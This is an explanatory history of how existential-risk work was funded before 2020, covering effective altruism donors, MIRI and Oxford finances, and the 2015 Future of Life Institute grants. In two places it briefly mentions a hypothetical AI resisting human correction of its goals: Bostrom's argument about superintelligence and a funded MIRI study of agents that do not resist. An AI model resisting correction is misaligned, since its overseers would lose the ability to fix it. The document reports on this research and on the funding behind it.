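# How existential-risk work was funded before 2020: the donors, funds and institutes around effective altruism

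## What existential-risk work is and the ways it can be funded

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential. Nuclear war, engineered pandemics and advanced artificial intelligence are among the possible causes. Around 2000 a few researchers began to treat these dangers as one subject, and over the next two decades private donors paid for most of their work. Many of those donors belonged to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to find out how to do the most good with money and working time.

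### The terms

The usual definition of existential risk goes back to a 2002 paper by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. Torres (2015) quotes it in *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*: the bad outcome would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The second part covers outcomes other than extinction, so a permanent dictatorship might qualify, as might a collapse of science from which no later generation recovered. It is very hard to tell in advance whether a loss is permanent, and philosophers have not settled the details of the definition. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, still asks whether the loss is one of potential or of expected value.

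A global catastrophic risk is a risk of worldwide harm, whether or not humanity could recover. This category is wider than existential risk, and Open Philanthropy preferred it. Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025, was a grantmaker funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Its *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2014) included anything that could worsen humanity's very long-term course, from a dramatic slowdown in the growth of living standards to extinction.

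The choice of term affects where money goes. A donor who cares only about extinction has little reason to fund work on a pandemic that would kill a tenth of humanity, but Open Philanthropy argued in a later post that even someone who cares only about the distant future should fund it. For almost every danger except perhaps AI, a catastrophe that kills hundreds of millions is far more likely than one that kills everybody, and civilisation might fail to recover from the smaller one. If the smaller catastrophe is a hundred times more likely and has a one per cent chance of causing permanent ruin, the two contribute equally to the total risk. Those figures are illustrative, and there is hardly any evidence on which to base better ones. The Black Death killed between 17 and 45 per cent of the world's population, but it came before modern growth began, and neither the world wars nor the 1918 influenza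 seems to have killed more than about 5 per cent.

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. The philosopher William MacAskill coined the word in 2017 (Steele 2022, *Longtermism*), after the main institutes had been founded. Longtermism is distinct from concern about existential risk. Someone who thinks extinction is likely this century has reason enough to act for the sake of people now alive, and a longtermist might prefer to work on better political institutions.

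### How extinction became a cause of effective altruism

Effective altruists began with the idea that a stranger abroad matters as much as a neighbour. If distance in space makes no moral difference, distance in time may not either, and far more people could live in the future than live now. If *N* people might live in the future, a project that lowers the probability of extinction by *p* saves *p* × *N* lives in expectation. If *N* is ten trillion, a number chosen only for the example, lowering the probability by one in a million saves ten million lives in expectation. Bostrom (2013) uses this kind of reasoning in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* to claim that, on many theories of value, even small reductions in existential risk have enormous expected value.

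Both numbers can be disputed. Some philosophers hold that preventing a person from coming into existence harms nobody. On their view, *N* includes only people already alive, about seven billion in 2013, and the same project saves seven thousand lives in expectation. The project is still worthwhile, but its expected value no longer far exceeds that of every other cause. The probability is even harder to defend, because nobody has a reliable way to measure how much a given grant lowers the chance of an unprecedented event.

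Luke Muehlhauser's *Four focus areas of effective altruism* (July 2013) listed poverty reduction, "meta" work (building up the movement and helping its members choose well), the far future and animal suffering, roughly in order of size and visibility. Muehlhauser ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small Californian organisation that studied how to make advanced AI safe, and had just attended a summit of the movement's main groups. Under the far future he named MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's group at Oxford, and added that a Cambridge centre might join them "if it gets funding".

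Muehlhauser had an obvious interest in seeing his own field on the list, but the field and the movement did overlap. MIRI also ran Less Wrong, a group blog and forum where, by his account, much of the movement's discussion took place. He also noted dissent from Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, and the researcher Paul Christiano, who had argued that even if nearly all value lies in the far future, nearer-term work such as poverty reduction might do more to secure it. The *EA Handbook*, a collection of the movement's essays, later reprinted the post alongside "Preventing Human Extinction", co-written by Peter Singer, the philosopher best known for his arguments about poverty and animals.

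*Introducing the EA Funds* (2017) still used this division. In it, the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that supports the movement, announced four donor funds, one for each of Muehlhauser's areas.

| Focus area, 2013 | Organisations Muehlhauser named | Fund, 2017 | First manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poverty reduction | GiveWell, Giving What We Can | Global Health and Development | Elie Hassenfeld |
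| Meta effective altruism | 80,000 Hours, Center for Applied Rationality | Movement-building | Nick Beckstead |
| The far future | Future of Humanity Institute, MIRI | Long-run future, soon called the Long-Term Future Fund | Nick Beckstead |
| Animal suffering | Effective Animal Activism | Animal Welfare | Lewis Bollard |

Years later, one reader of the 2013 post complained that people had started talking about "the four cause areas" as if no others could exist, although Muehlhauser had said that others might become prominent.

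### What the money bought

Most of the funding paid for people's time. At Oxford it paid philosophers, and researchers who tried to forecast what new technologies would do. At MIRI it paid mathematicians and computer scientists. It also paid biosecurity specialists to work on preventing or containing the worst pandemics, and policy staff to write proposals for governments and companies. Donors also funded conferences and training. The Center for Applied Rationality taught reasoning skills, and 80,000 Hours advised people on which careers would do the most good. Open Philanthropy's 2014 list of things a donor might pay for included food stockpiles and refuges for survivors, but donors mostly chose research, advocacy and recruiting more researchers.

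Funding was small at first. Open Philanthropy estimated that the organisations working on global catastrophic risk in general had combined budgets of a few million dollars a year. The Future of Humanity Institute and MIRI were the largest, with about $1.1 million each.

Companies and governments, the usual funders of research, had weak incentives to fund this work. A company cannot easily sell protection against extinction, because it would also protect people who don't pay, and most of those who would benefit are not yet born. Governments have a milder form of the same problem. A country with one per cent of the world's people bears the whole cost of its own precautions but receives roughly one per cent of the benefit to the living. The minister who approved the spending will also probably have left office before anyone could tell whether it worked. Open Philanthropy thought these weak incentives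 could make the field a good fit for philanthropy, even for a donor who gives the distant future no special weight.

Research councils' limited support is harder to explain, since they fund much work that no market would. The obstacle was probably method, because reviewers judge a proposal by the standards of a discipline and existential risk fell between several. Bostrom conceded that much of the risk might lie in speculative scenarios that no rigorous method can assign a precise probability. Governments did fund work where scientists had something to count or observe. NASA, for example, looked for dangerous asteroids, which Muehlhauser cited as work on existential threats outside effective altruism. Private foundations also found it easier to fund work on familiar dangers. The Skoll Global Threats Fund made about $10 million of grants in 2011, chiefly on climate change.

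Another possible explanation is that the proposals were weak. Open Philanthropy admitted in 2014 that it did not have a strong understanding of how extra money would reduce the risks, or of what existing organisations had achieved. Carl Shulman, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, had warned it that people who believe the risks are large are also more likely to publish estimates of them. A sceptical reviewer at a research council could have raised similar concerns.

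### The channels

Ways of funding existential-risk work differ mainly in who chooses the recipients. In a foundation with staff, paid investigators choose them. Open Philanthropy, which selected causes by their importance, neglectedness and tractability, advised Good Ventures, the foundation of Tuna and Moskovitz, on which grants to make. Such a funder can support an institute for years and end its support gradually. GiveWell's *Good Ventures and giving now vs. later* (2015) describes "exit grants", which give a recipient time to adjust when the funder changes its mind. The main shortage is staff time. The same post reports that the team had less time than money, so a good project could go without a grant because nobody had looked into it.

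A wealthy person who gives directly can decide in an afternoon and doesn't have to justify the decision to anyone in writing, but the recipient then depends on that one person's continued interest. Some donors kept control of their money but relied on someone else's judgement. Members of the EA Giving Group, for example, deferred to Nick Beckstead, who also worked at Open Philanthropy.

In regranting, the donor gives to an intermediary, who chooses the final recipients. This suits a donor who knows which problem matters but does not know the people working on it.

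In a pooled fund, many donors each choose a cause and contribute money, and a manager or committee makes the grants. The Centre for Effective Altruism hoped that small donors acting together could have the influence of a major foundation. But all the first managers of its funds worked at GiveWell or Open Philanthropy, so donors who wanted a view independent of those organizations were unlikely to get one. The Centre acknowledged this drawback but said these managers knew best which funding gaps Open Philanthropy would leave.

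In a donor lottery, donors pool their money and a random draw decides which of them directs all of it. Someone who puts $5,000 into a pot of $100,000 has a 5 per cent chance of winning. On average she still directs $5,000, but only the winner has to spend weeks studying where the money should go.

Institutes also asked the public for donations. These fundraisers tend to bring in many small gifts, usually as general support, which an organisation can spend as it sees fit. They take staff time every year, but they make an institute less dependent on any single donor.

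The last channel is direct employment, in which a company that builds AI hires its own safety researchers. The company sets the research agenda and pays for the work through its payroll, so the spending doesn't appear in grant totals.

### What a gift changes when another donor is watching

Before giving, a careful donor asks how much more money an organisation could use well, which is called its room for more funding. She should also ask whether her gift would lead another donor to give less, so that the organisation gains less than she gives. This effect is called displacement.

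Suppose an institute needs $1 million for the coming year, and a large funder will cover whatever other donors don't. If a small donor gives $100,000, the effect of her gift depends on how the large funder reacts.

| Large funder's reaction | Large funder pays | Institute receives in total | Institute gains | Large funder keeps for other grants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cuts its grant by the full $100,000 | $900,000 | $1,000,000 | $0 | $100,000 |
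| Cuts its grant by half that sum | $950,000 | $1,050,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Does not cut its grant | $1,000,000 | $1,100,000 | $100,000 | $0 |

The top row shows a funder that promises to fill the gap and does exactly that. The small donor has paid for a tenth of the institute's year, but the institute has no more money than if she had given nothing. Her $100,000 has in effect gone to whatever the large funder supports next. In the bottom row, the institute gains the whole $100,000, but this takes it above the $1 million it said it needed, so the extra may do little good this year.

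A displaced gift can therefore still do good. Let *d* be the share of the gift that the large funder takes back, *v* the value the small donor sees in an extra dollar at the institute, and *w* the value she sees in an extra dollar in the large funder's hands. Each dollar she gives is then worth (1 − *d*)*v* + *dw*. If *v* and *w* are equal, *d* drops out and displacement doesn't change the value of her gift. This was roughly the Centre for Effective Altruism's reassurance in 2017, when it called money that merely added to Open Philanthropy's spending in an area "still a great outcome". Suppose instead that she thinks the institute is five times as good as the funder's next choice, so that *v* is 1 and *w* is 0.2. Under full displacement, her $100,000 does as much good as an extra $20,000 at the institute, and under half displacement, as much as an extra $60,000. The donors who lose most from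 displacement are those who disagree with the large funder, and they often have the most reason to give separately.

Displacement also gives each donor a reason to keep quiet and wait for the other to pay. GiveWell's *Donor coordination and the “giver’s dilemma”* (2014) describes a donor who told GiveWell of a plan to give $1 million to a deworming charity, for which GiveWell's target was $6.3 million. If GiveWell had not known of the plan, the charity would have raised about $7.3 million. Keeping the target and steering other money elsewhere would have left the charity with no more than it would have raised without the gift. GiveWell increased the target to $6.8 million, so the $1 million gift added $500,000, as in the middle row of the table.

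A year later GiveWell compared three policies for Good Ventures. Good Ventures could wait and fill the gaps that remained, which GiveWell called "funging" (from "fungible") and which amounts to full displacement. It could match each outside dollar with one of its own, so that a gift brought in twice its value, but then other people's choices would influence where its money went. Or it could commit in advance to a fixed share. GiveWell chose the fixed share and recommended about $44.4 million, half of the total gap that GiveWell thought suitable for individual donors. GiveWell dropped this approach in 2016.

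Even when a funder paid a fixed share of each gap, other donors' gifts could reduce what it paid later. Reflective Disequilibrium's *Annual 'splitting' of funding gaps can be partial funging* (2016) objects that an unfilled gap can carry over into the next year. If a donor gives $100,000 today, next year's gap may be $100,000 smaller, and a funder that pays half of every gap would then pay $50,000 less. If the remaining shortfall kept carrying over, the funder would save another $25,000 the year after, then $12,500, and its total savings would approach the original $100,000.

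These cases all involve poverty charities, which had many individual supporters worth encouraging. GiveWell acknowledged that other donors' incentives matter less when a project has no other likely backers, as was the case for much existential-risk work. A large funder could then reasonably pay for nearly everything, though the institute would come to depend on it. *How should large donors coordinate with small donors*, a post on the movement's forum, proposed leaving small donors a 20 per cent share and raised the same worry about dependence. An institute that gets four-fifths of its budget from one source cannot replace that money through a public appeal if the grant ends.

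## 2000 to 2013: early patrons and the first institutes

The earliest organisations in the field depended on one or two rich people, years before any large foundation took an interest. Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the oldest of them, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, in July 2000. "The Singularity" referred to a hypothetical moment when self-improving machines would overtake human intelligence. The institute changed its name to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in January 2013.

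The institute's first donors were funding an attempt to build AI as well as research on making it safe. When Yudkowsky (2001) announced that the institute could now accept tax-deductible gifts, he gave its long-term purpose as bringing about the Singularity directly. It would build a "seed AI" that could understand and rewrite itself, and study how to give such a machine benevolent goals. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* records how this aim later changed. Until 2006, the institute's tax forms gave its purpose as creating a "Friendly, self-improving" AI. In 2010 it added a line about improving humanity's chance of surviving future technologies, and by 2013 it said it would build an AI "as necessary". Any total for early existential-risk funding therefore includes gifts to people who hoped to build the dangerous machine themselves, safely and before anyone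 else. It seems fair to count those gifts, since the institute worried about a machine's goals from the start.

### Matched appeals and the Singularity Institute

The institute had very little money in its first few years. *SIAI—An Examination* (2011), by a Less Wrong reader who was considering a donation, reviews its tax filings for 2002 to 2009 and lists a balance of about $32,000 at the end of 2004. Yudkowsky was paid through research grants, and because he was also an officer of the charity, the forms include a statement that no public funds went into the grants. Presumably the founders or people close to them put up the money.

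Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, increased the scale of the institute's funding. Between December 2005 and February 2006 he matched other people's gifts up to $100,000, and the appeal reached that limit. He joined the institute's board of advisers shortly before the appeal closed, and that spring he helped to start the Singularity Summit, an annual public conference on future technology. In 2007 Thiel gave $125,000, Robert Zahra $123,000 and Brian Cartmell $75,000. Their combined $323,000 was most of the institute's donated income for the year. The Less Wrong reader had expected to find a broad base of small donors, and admitted to having been very wrong.

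According to Live Forever Club's *Thiel Foundation*, Thiel put up half of a $400,000 matching fund in May 2007, which would be $200,000. The tax filings are better evidence of what he paid. Other donors may not have given enough to draw the whole match, or some of the money may have arrived in another tax year.

A match multiplies small gifts only if the patron would otherwise have kept his money. If Thiel would have given the institute $100,000 anyway, a supporter who sent $100 added $100, not $200. But matching drives also gave the institute a deadline and a reason to write to supporters, and it kept running them. In December 2010 Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and Edwin Evans, who was the institute's chairman by 2014, offered to match $125,000. A fully matched drive would raise $250,000 in a month, about half the institute's annual spending at the time.

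That estimate of its spending comes from Karnofsky (2011), the notes of a February 2011 conversation between GiveWell's co-founder and institute staff. Staff put annual costs at around $500,000 and the past year's income at $500,000 to $700,000, including $250,000 from Thiel. The notes describe these figures as rough. ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, which reproduces data from the tax filings, lists $756,000 in contributions for 2010. If Thiel gave his $250,000 in that calendar year, he supplied a third of that total.

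| Year | Contributions | Programme income | Gains from asset sales | Spending | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | $756,000 | $159,000 | $0 | $645,000 | $440,000 |
| 2011 | $664,000 | $282,000 | $0 | $956,000 | $430,000 |
| 2012 | $1,006,000 | $295,000 | $332,000 | $1,314,000 | $752,000 |
| 2013 | $1,329,000 | $1,000 | $366,000 | $702,000 | $1,778,000 |

The programme income makes the institute look less dependent on donors than it was. Most of it probably came from the Summit, which had been free until 2008 and then began to charge for tickets and accept sponsors. But the conference cost nearly as much as it earned (staff told Karnofsky it was "slightly" revenue-positive), so it could pay for very little research. In December 2012 the institute sold the Summit to Singularity University, a Californian education business, and the sale probably accounts for much of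 the income from assets. Spending then fell by almost half. The institute's net assets could cover about five months of spending at that year's rate at the end of 2011, and two and a half years of spending two years later.

### What Thiel and Tallinn gave, and why

MIRI's *Top Contributors* lists a total of $1,627,000 from the Thiel Foundation. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* gives 2015 as apparently the last year Thiel donated to the field. The donor totals fit that date reasonably well. Live Forever Club reported the same total for his gifts to MIRI in August 2019, and it was unchanged in April 2026, when MIRI listed him among its past contributors. Spread over the ten years from 2006, his support averages about $160,000 a year. That would be a small grant for a foundation, but in some years MIRI depended on it to pay its staff.

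It is hard to say how much fear of extinction motivated Thiel. AI safety work was then closely tied to transhumanism, the movement to overcome human limits with technology, and the early Summits drew on the same circle. A donor in 2006 could support the institute because he feared advanced AI or because he wanted it sooner, and the institute's stated purpose covered both. Thiel's interest in the people around the institute also went beyond AI. In 2012 Michael Vassar left its presidency to start MetaMed, a company selling personalised medical research, with Tallinn as a partner and $500,000 from Thiel. The whole institute had been spending about that much a year when Karnofsky interviewed its staff.

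Tallinn's reasons are better documented, although the account is second-hand. According to the institute's staff, he spent several days in the San Francisco Bay Area looking for anyone with a good rebuttal to its ideas, found nobody, and became a donor. A few days of asking in one region is a weak test. Karnofsky had already told the staff that their arguments might lack strong rebuttals because the people best placed to answer them were ignoring the institute. Even so, he said that a conversation with Tallinn might push him towards changing his mind, which suggests that a respected patron could help the institute persuade others as well as fund it. The two men corresponded about the institute that May and June.

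Tallinn's total to 2013 is uncertain. MIRI credits him with $1,631,447, almost exactly Thiel's figure, but that total covers the period to April 2026 and includes matching funds his gifts attracted. If he and Evans split the $125,000 match evenly, his share would have been $62,500. Most of his giving to the field came later.

### A benefactor at Oxford

The Future of Humanity Institute's patron gave far more than Thiel gave MIRI, but only a small part of the gift paid for the institute. James Martin, a technology entrepreneur, gave Oxford more than £70 million in 2005, then the largest donation in the university's history. Asterisk's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* recounts how Bostrom heard from another philosopher, Julian Savulescu, that Martin was planning to fund research on the future, and made his case to the university's development office. According to a story told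 at the institute, Bostrom sat beside Martin at a dinner for donors, though after twenty years nobody seems sure of the details. *The misfit prodigy*, a profile of Bostrom, also describes the seed grant as small. The Decoder's *Nick Bostrom sparked a global AI debate but his institute couldn't survive* notes that Oxford's Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics gave early support too.

After that the institute had to find other funders. Surf Wiki lists the insurer Amlin, the European Research Council and the Leverhulme Trust among its largest, alongside donors who began giving only in 2015. The list covers the institute's whole life, so it does not show who funded it in any given year before 2013. Amlin, the council and the trust provided corporate and academic funding, which the Singularity Institute hardly had. A research council or an academic trust would consider an application from an Oxford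 philosopher, and an insurer had commercial reasons to care about catastrophes that its models might miss.

### What each kind of money allowed

The Singularity Institute could hire anyone its donors would accept. Yudkowsky had no degree, and no university would have made him a research fellow for his online essays. In early 2011 he earned about $80,000 a year, while another researcher, Anna Salamon, earned $36,000. Visiting fellows got room and board, and a few also got $1,500 a month. The fellowship cost about $15,000 a month, roughly a third of the institute's spending, and staff said that donations had almost covered it. Some of the fellows or their friends seem to have ended up donating.

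The institute could also change its plans without asking a funder. It launched a programming language called Flare in 2001 and cancelled it in 2003. By 2011 Yudkowsky was turning his essays into books on rationality, and Vassar wanted to assemble a panel of experts to sort out the scientific literature on subjects such as diet. Yudkowsky was also publishing a long Harry Potter story online about a hero trained in scientific reasoning. A grant committee would probably not have paid for the story, but at least four of MIRI's major donors in 2013 first came across the institute through it.

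This freedom had drawbacks. Staff told Karnofsky that they hesitated to release generally useful findings about AI because these might help someone build a dangerous system first. A charity whose supporters already share its worries can be this cautious for some time, but the caution left it with little to show anyone else. Karnofsky saw few achievements he would call impressive, and the staff put this down partly to how often they had changed course. Depending on enthusiasts had therefore freed the charity from academic judgement, but made it harder to recruit donors who relied on such judgement.

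The institute's small administration was also a weakness. In November 2009 an intern, Amy Willey, discovered that a former contractor had stolen from the institute. The reported loss was $118,803, nearly a fifth of that year's gross receipts of $631,794, though the institute later recovered some of it through legal action. A university, with its own finance office, might have caught the theft sooner and could certainly have absorbed the loss more easily.

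At Oxford, Bostrom had more standing but less freedom. The philosophy faculty housed the institute, so its researchers were employed on university terms. Oxford's name helped the institute with journalists, officials and other academics, and attracted colleagues who would not have moved to a group house in California. But an academic grant normally pays for a stated project over a fixed number of years. To keep a researcher after that, a director must win another grant by describing the work in terms that reviewers from an existing discipline will accept. Researchers could still pursue speculative questions if they were attached to a fundable topic, or if a benefactor gave money with few restrictions. Bostrom remembered the early institute as "a little space" for working full-time on big-picture questions, and Martin's money had made that possible.

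Open Philanthropy estimated that by 2014 the two institutes had budgets of about the same size. University status had given the Oxford group different funders but not more money. It also meant that the group's researchers needed to publish in academic journals to keep their careers open. Administrative friction at Oxford remained a problem until the institute closed in 2024, and The Decoder attributes the closure to it.

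### Two later institutes

Seth Baum and Tony Barrett, both researchers in risk analysis, founded the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute in 2011 as an independent American think tank to study and compare several kinds of catastrophic risk. Its subject was wider than MIRI's, but it had no university backing and no following like the one Yudkowsky's writing had built. Its budget was smaller than MIRI's or the Oxford institute's. A general think tank on catastrophe is in an awkward position with donors, because those who fear AI most would rather fund AI specialists, and the same holds for nuclear war or pandemics.

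The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, by contrast, began with well-known names. Tallinn founded it at Cambridge with the philosopher Huw Price and the astronomer Martin Rees, a former president of the Royal Society. They announced their plans in 2012, and Timelines Wiki dates the launch to 2013. That summer Muehlhauser was still treating the centre as a prospect that depended on funding, so it had evidently gained public attention through its founders' prestige well before it could pay for researchers. Tallinn, who had begun by matching other people's gifts to a charity he did not run, was now helping to design an academic institution that could apply for money elsewhere.

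### The older foundations

Much larger sums were already going to nuclear security and biosecurity. The MacArthur Foundation and the Carnegie Corporation of New York had supported research on arms control since the 1980s, and the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation ran a biosecurity programme through most of the 2000s. In 2001 Ted Turner, the founder of CNN, pledged $250 million over five years to start the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a charity working to secure nuclear weapons and materials. As announced, the pledge came to $50 million a year, nearly eighty times what the Singularity Institute spent in 2010, but its value soon dropped because the shares he meant to give fell in price.

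Hardly any of this money reached groups that described their work as reducing existential risk. One reason is that the older funders could justify their work without that idea. A single stolen warhead could kill a hundred thousand people, which is reason enough to guard it even if the species is not at risk. A donor concerned mainly with extinction might instead have paid for research on whether humanity could survive the loss of harvests after a full-scale nuclear war.

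The older foundations also shared the research councils' difficulty with method. Their staff could judge a proposal on enriched uranium or disease surveillance and check afterwards whether a site had become more secure, but most had no programme that could fund a plan for friendly AI. The Singularity Institute wasn't pressing them very hard, either. When Karnofsky asked in 2011 whether substantially more funding would let it expand, the institute's staff said they had no immediate plans for more money, though a project to build a friendly AI might one day cost several million dollars a year.

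Some of the older foundations' grants probably lowered the risk of human extinction, whatever their staff called the work. Safeguards against accidental nuclear war, for example, protect future generations as well as people now alive. If such grants count, existential-risk funding before 2013 was many times larger than the new institutes' budgets. But the older foundations gave almost nothing to work on advanced AI, which had to rely on patrons such as Thiel and Tallinn.

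## 2014 to 2016: Elon Musk's donation and the first open grant competition

In 2014 Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book about what might happen if people built machines far more intelligent than themselves. He argued that people might be unable to correct such a machine once it was running, so its builders would have to get its goals right beforehand. The book became a bestseller, with endorsements from Bill Gates and from Elon Musk, who ran the car maker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX.

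That year Tallinn and the MIT physicist Max Tegmark helped found the Future of Life Institute, a charity near Boston that relied almost entirely on volunteers. In January 2015 it held a three-day conference on AI in Puerto Rico for 79 people. Tallinn paid for all of it, as the institute's *2015 Annual Report* (2016) acknowledges. The institute also published an open letter calling for research to make AI "robust and beneficial". About 8,600 people signed it that year, including research leaders at Facebook, IBM and Microsoft and the founders of DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory.

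Musk pledged $10 million soon after the conference. Kumar (2015), in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, quotes his reason: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important". Musk presented his donation as agreement with computer scientists, whereas Thiel and Tallinn had backed a small charity that most computer scientists ignored. The letter's mild wording probably helped, since a researcher could sign it without believing that AI might cause human extinction.

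### The call for proposals

On 22 January the Future of Life Institute opened a competition for about $6 million of Musk's money and kept the other $4 million for later. Its *Grants RFP Overview* (2015) offered roughly $100,000 to $500,000 for a project of up to three years, and $500,000 to $1.5 million for an AI policy centre. The institute expected about half the money to go to computer science, a fifth to policy, and the rest to education and a mixture of law, ethics and economics.

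Any project was eligible if it aimed to make AI more robust or beneficial and not just more capable. The institute gave priority to work that would still matter if AI became far more capable, but it also accepted near-term problems whose solutions looked like first steps. It also wanted projects that companies, or agencies such as the National Science Foundation, would probably not fund. These conditions were hard to reconcile, because a computer scientist who proves that programs meet their specifications could honestly call that a first step towards safe advanced AI, and might already have a government grant for it.

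Applicants sent a short summary by 1 March. A panel chose which of them could submit a full proposal of up to 15 pages by 17 May, and expert reviewers then assessed the full proposals. About 300 people and groups applied, asking for $105 million in total.

GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) describes some problems caused by the tight schedule and the shortage of money. On reviewers' advice, the institute told finalists that proposals for less than $100,000 were more likely to succeed, although the call had given that sum as the approximate minimum. The call also capped overheads at 15 per cent, and some applicants didn't know whether they were supposed to negotiate this with their universities. Several considered withdrawing because the proposal looked like too much work for so little money.

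Some leading institutions withdrew strong proposals between the rounds. GiveWell suspected that pressure to keep budgets low was one reason, and that this pressure might help explain why few of the winners worked on deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks. If so, the savings on each grant were not worth it, because deep learning was already behind much of the recent progress in AI.

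### The awards of 1 July 2015

The institute announced 37 awards. Its published list adds up to $6.7 million, which divides roughly as follows.

| Recipients | Awards | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| University computer scientists | 17 | $3.13 million | 47% |
| Other research projects, including MIRI, individual researchers, law and economics | 15 | $1.63 million | 24% |
| Joint Oxford and Cambridge strategy centre | 1 | $1.50 million | 22% |
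| Conferences and education | 4 | $0.45 million | 7% |

Two of the 17 computer scientists, Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Francesca Rossi of Padua, already advised the institute. The other 15 received $2.5 million, or 37 per cent of the total. That is probably the best estimate of the share that went to academic computer scientists new to the subject, though a few may have been interested in it earlier.

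The grants were small. The median research project received about $130,000 in all, and ten of the 32 received less than $100,000. Kaj Sotala's project on teaching machines human-like concepts got the least, $20,000, and Russell's work on aligning machines with human values got the most, $342,727.

The Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* summarizes a range of projects. Thomas Dietterich of Oregon State University planned to build systems that recognize situations their designers did not foresee, and then behave cautiously or ask a person for help. Owain Evans of Oxford set out to have machines learn people's preferences from their choices while allowing for people's mistakes. The usual methods assume that people choose optimally, so a machine observing someone procrastinate might infer that he values delay. Benja Fallenstein of MIRI studied simplified models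 of an agent that does not resist when its programmers try to correct its goals. Peter Asaro, at the New School in New York, asked who should be liable when an autonomous machine causes harm.

The Future of Life Institute's annual report put the round's awards at $7.1 million, while its later *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* puts them at $6.5 million. The institute paid multi-year awards in yearly instalments and made the later ones depend on progress, so some grants may have shrunk or ended early. Because of these instalments, estimates of annual spending on AI safety spread the awards over several years.

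Many of the people involved knew each other. Russell and Rossi, who won the two largest project grants, sat on the Future of Life Institute's scientific advisory board. Daniel Dewey, a research fellow at the Future of Humanity Institute, helped run the competition in which his employer won the biggest award. Tallinn had co-founded both the Future of Life Institute and the Cambridge centre that shared that award. An outsider could reasonably have wondered how independent the decisions were, though in a field this small it would have been hard to find knowledgeable reviewers with no friends among the applicants.

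### Why Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000

Open Philanthropy, then part of GiveWell, followed the competition from the start. Its programme officer Howie Lempel read the first-round applications with Dario Amodei, an AI researcher who advised it and later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. They concluded that $6 million would leave some promising proposals unfunded. In May, Open Philanthropy told the institute to expect at least $1 million. Its staff then attended the panel's meeting in late June and decided to contribute $1,186,000, enough to fund every proposal the panel had ranked among the strongest.

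Funding extra projects was only part of Open Philanthropy's reason for contributing. It saw the competition as the first set of grants aimed at mainstream academic work on AI safety, and it feared that good researchers who were turned down would lose interest in the subject. There was little risk that its money would replace Musk's, because he had capped his share at $6 million from the outset. Open Philanthropy thought it fairly likely that some of the projects would have found money elsewhere, but did not consider this a major concern.

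Open Philanthropy's grant also helped work around a condition on Musk's $6 million, which had to be paid out evenly at $2 million a year for three years. If the panel chose a one-year project costing $300,000, the same amount would be left over in each of the next two years, because a three-year project would need money in the first year too. That one choice would leave $600,000 unspent. Lempel helped rework the budgets of about ten projects, stretching some over a longer period, and the grant made it possible to fund others as they were.

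GiveWell also noted that the institute had conflicting incentives. It had reason to point out weak proposals because it was a partner, but also reason to praise them because it was asking for money. After the first round, the institute had passed on an estimate of how many proposals were high-quality. When Open Philanthropy read the proposals, it found significantly fewer very strong ones than the estimate had implied.

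### What Open Philanthropy found in 2017

After a year and a half, Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) gave a mixed assessment. Many of the judgements were made by Dewey, who had by then become Open Philanthropy's programme officer for AI. He was well informed but hardly neutral, since he had helped to run the competition. He believed that four of the 37 projects were particularly likely to help the field grow. Nine more seemed good enough that Open Philanthropy might have funded them itself, and unlikely to have happened without the competition. By this count, about a third of the awards were clear successes.

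Open Philanthropy was less impressed by six policy and strategy projects, which it probably wouldn't have funded. Another eight awards went to people or organisations within effective altruism that were somewhat likely to have done similar work anyway. Open Philanthropy had not examined the projects in depth and had low confidence in most of these judgements.

It could only roughly estimate the effect of its own money. About eight projects had been below the funding cutoff when it decided to contribute, and their first-year reports suggested that six had gone fairly well and two had made less progress than expected. Without the extra money, though, the panel might still have funded some of the eight by trimming everyone's budget. Lempel thought taking part had been worth the money but was less sure it had been worth his time, which was a serious reservation because the funder was shorter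 of staff than of money.

Open Philanthropy had also become more worried about relabelling, in which researchers describe work they would have done anyway as AI safety. The call's broad terms had made this easy. The institute counted 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops that grantees had organised or attended, but relabelled projects produce papers too. Many of the three-year projects cost only about $60,000 a year, less than Open Philanthropy would have expected to pay for one graduate student. A grant that small can help an existing laboratory but is unlikely to persuade a professor to change research direction.

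The clearest sign of wider influence came from government. A programme director at the National Science Foundation contacted Russell, partly because of the open letter, and Russell pressed for wording similar to the institute's in one of the foundation's own funding calls. Open Philanthropy also suspected a link to a new explainable AI programme at DARPA, the American military's research agency, but had no specific evidence. Much of the National Science Foundation's interest seems to have come from the letter, which the institute had published before it had any grants to give.

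### The strategy centre and the Leverhulme centre

The largest award, $1.5 million (about £1 million), went to the Future of Humanity Institute and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk for a joint centre on AI strategy. The call for proposals had asked for a centre that would forecast how AI might develop and compare possible policies on criteria such as whether anyone could check that countries or companies were complying, and whether the policy would hold back useful technology.

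According to the University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015), the grant would make Bostrom's group the world's largest research institute working on smarter-than-human AI. The grant was large for the field. It gave the two institutes a combined $500,000 a year for three years, and that annual sum was nearly half of his group's entire 2014 budget. But it ran no longer than the other multi-year grants.

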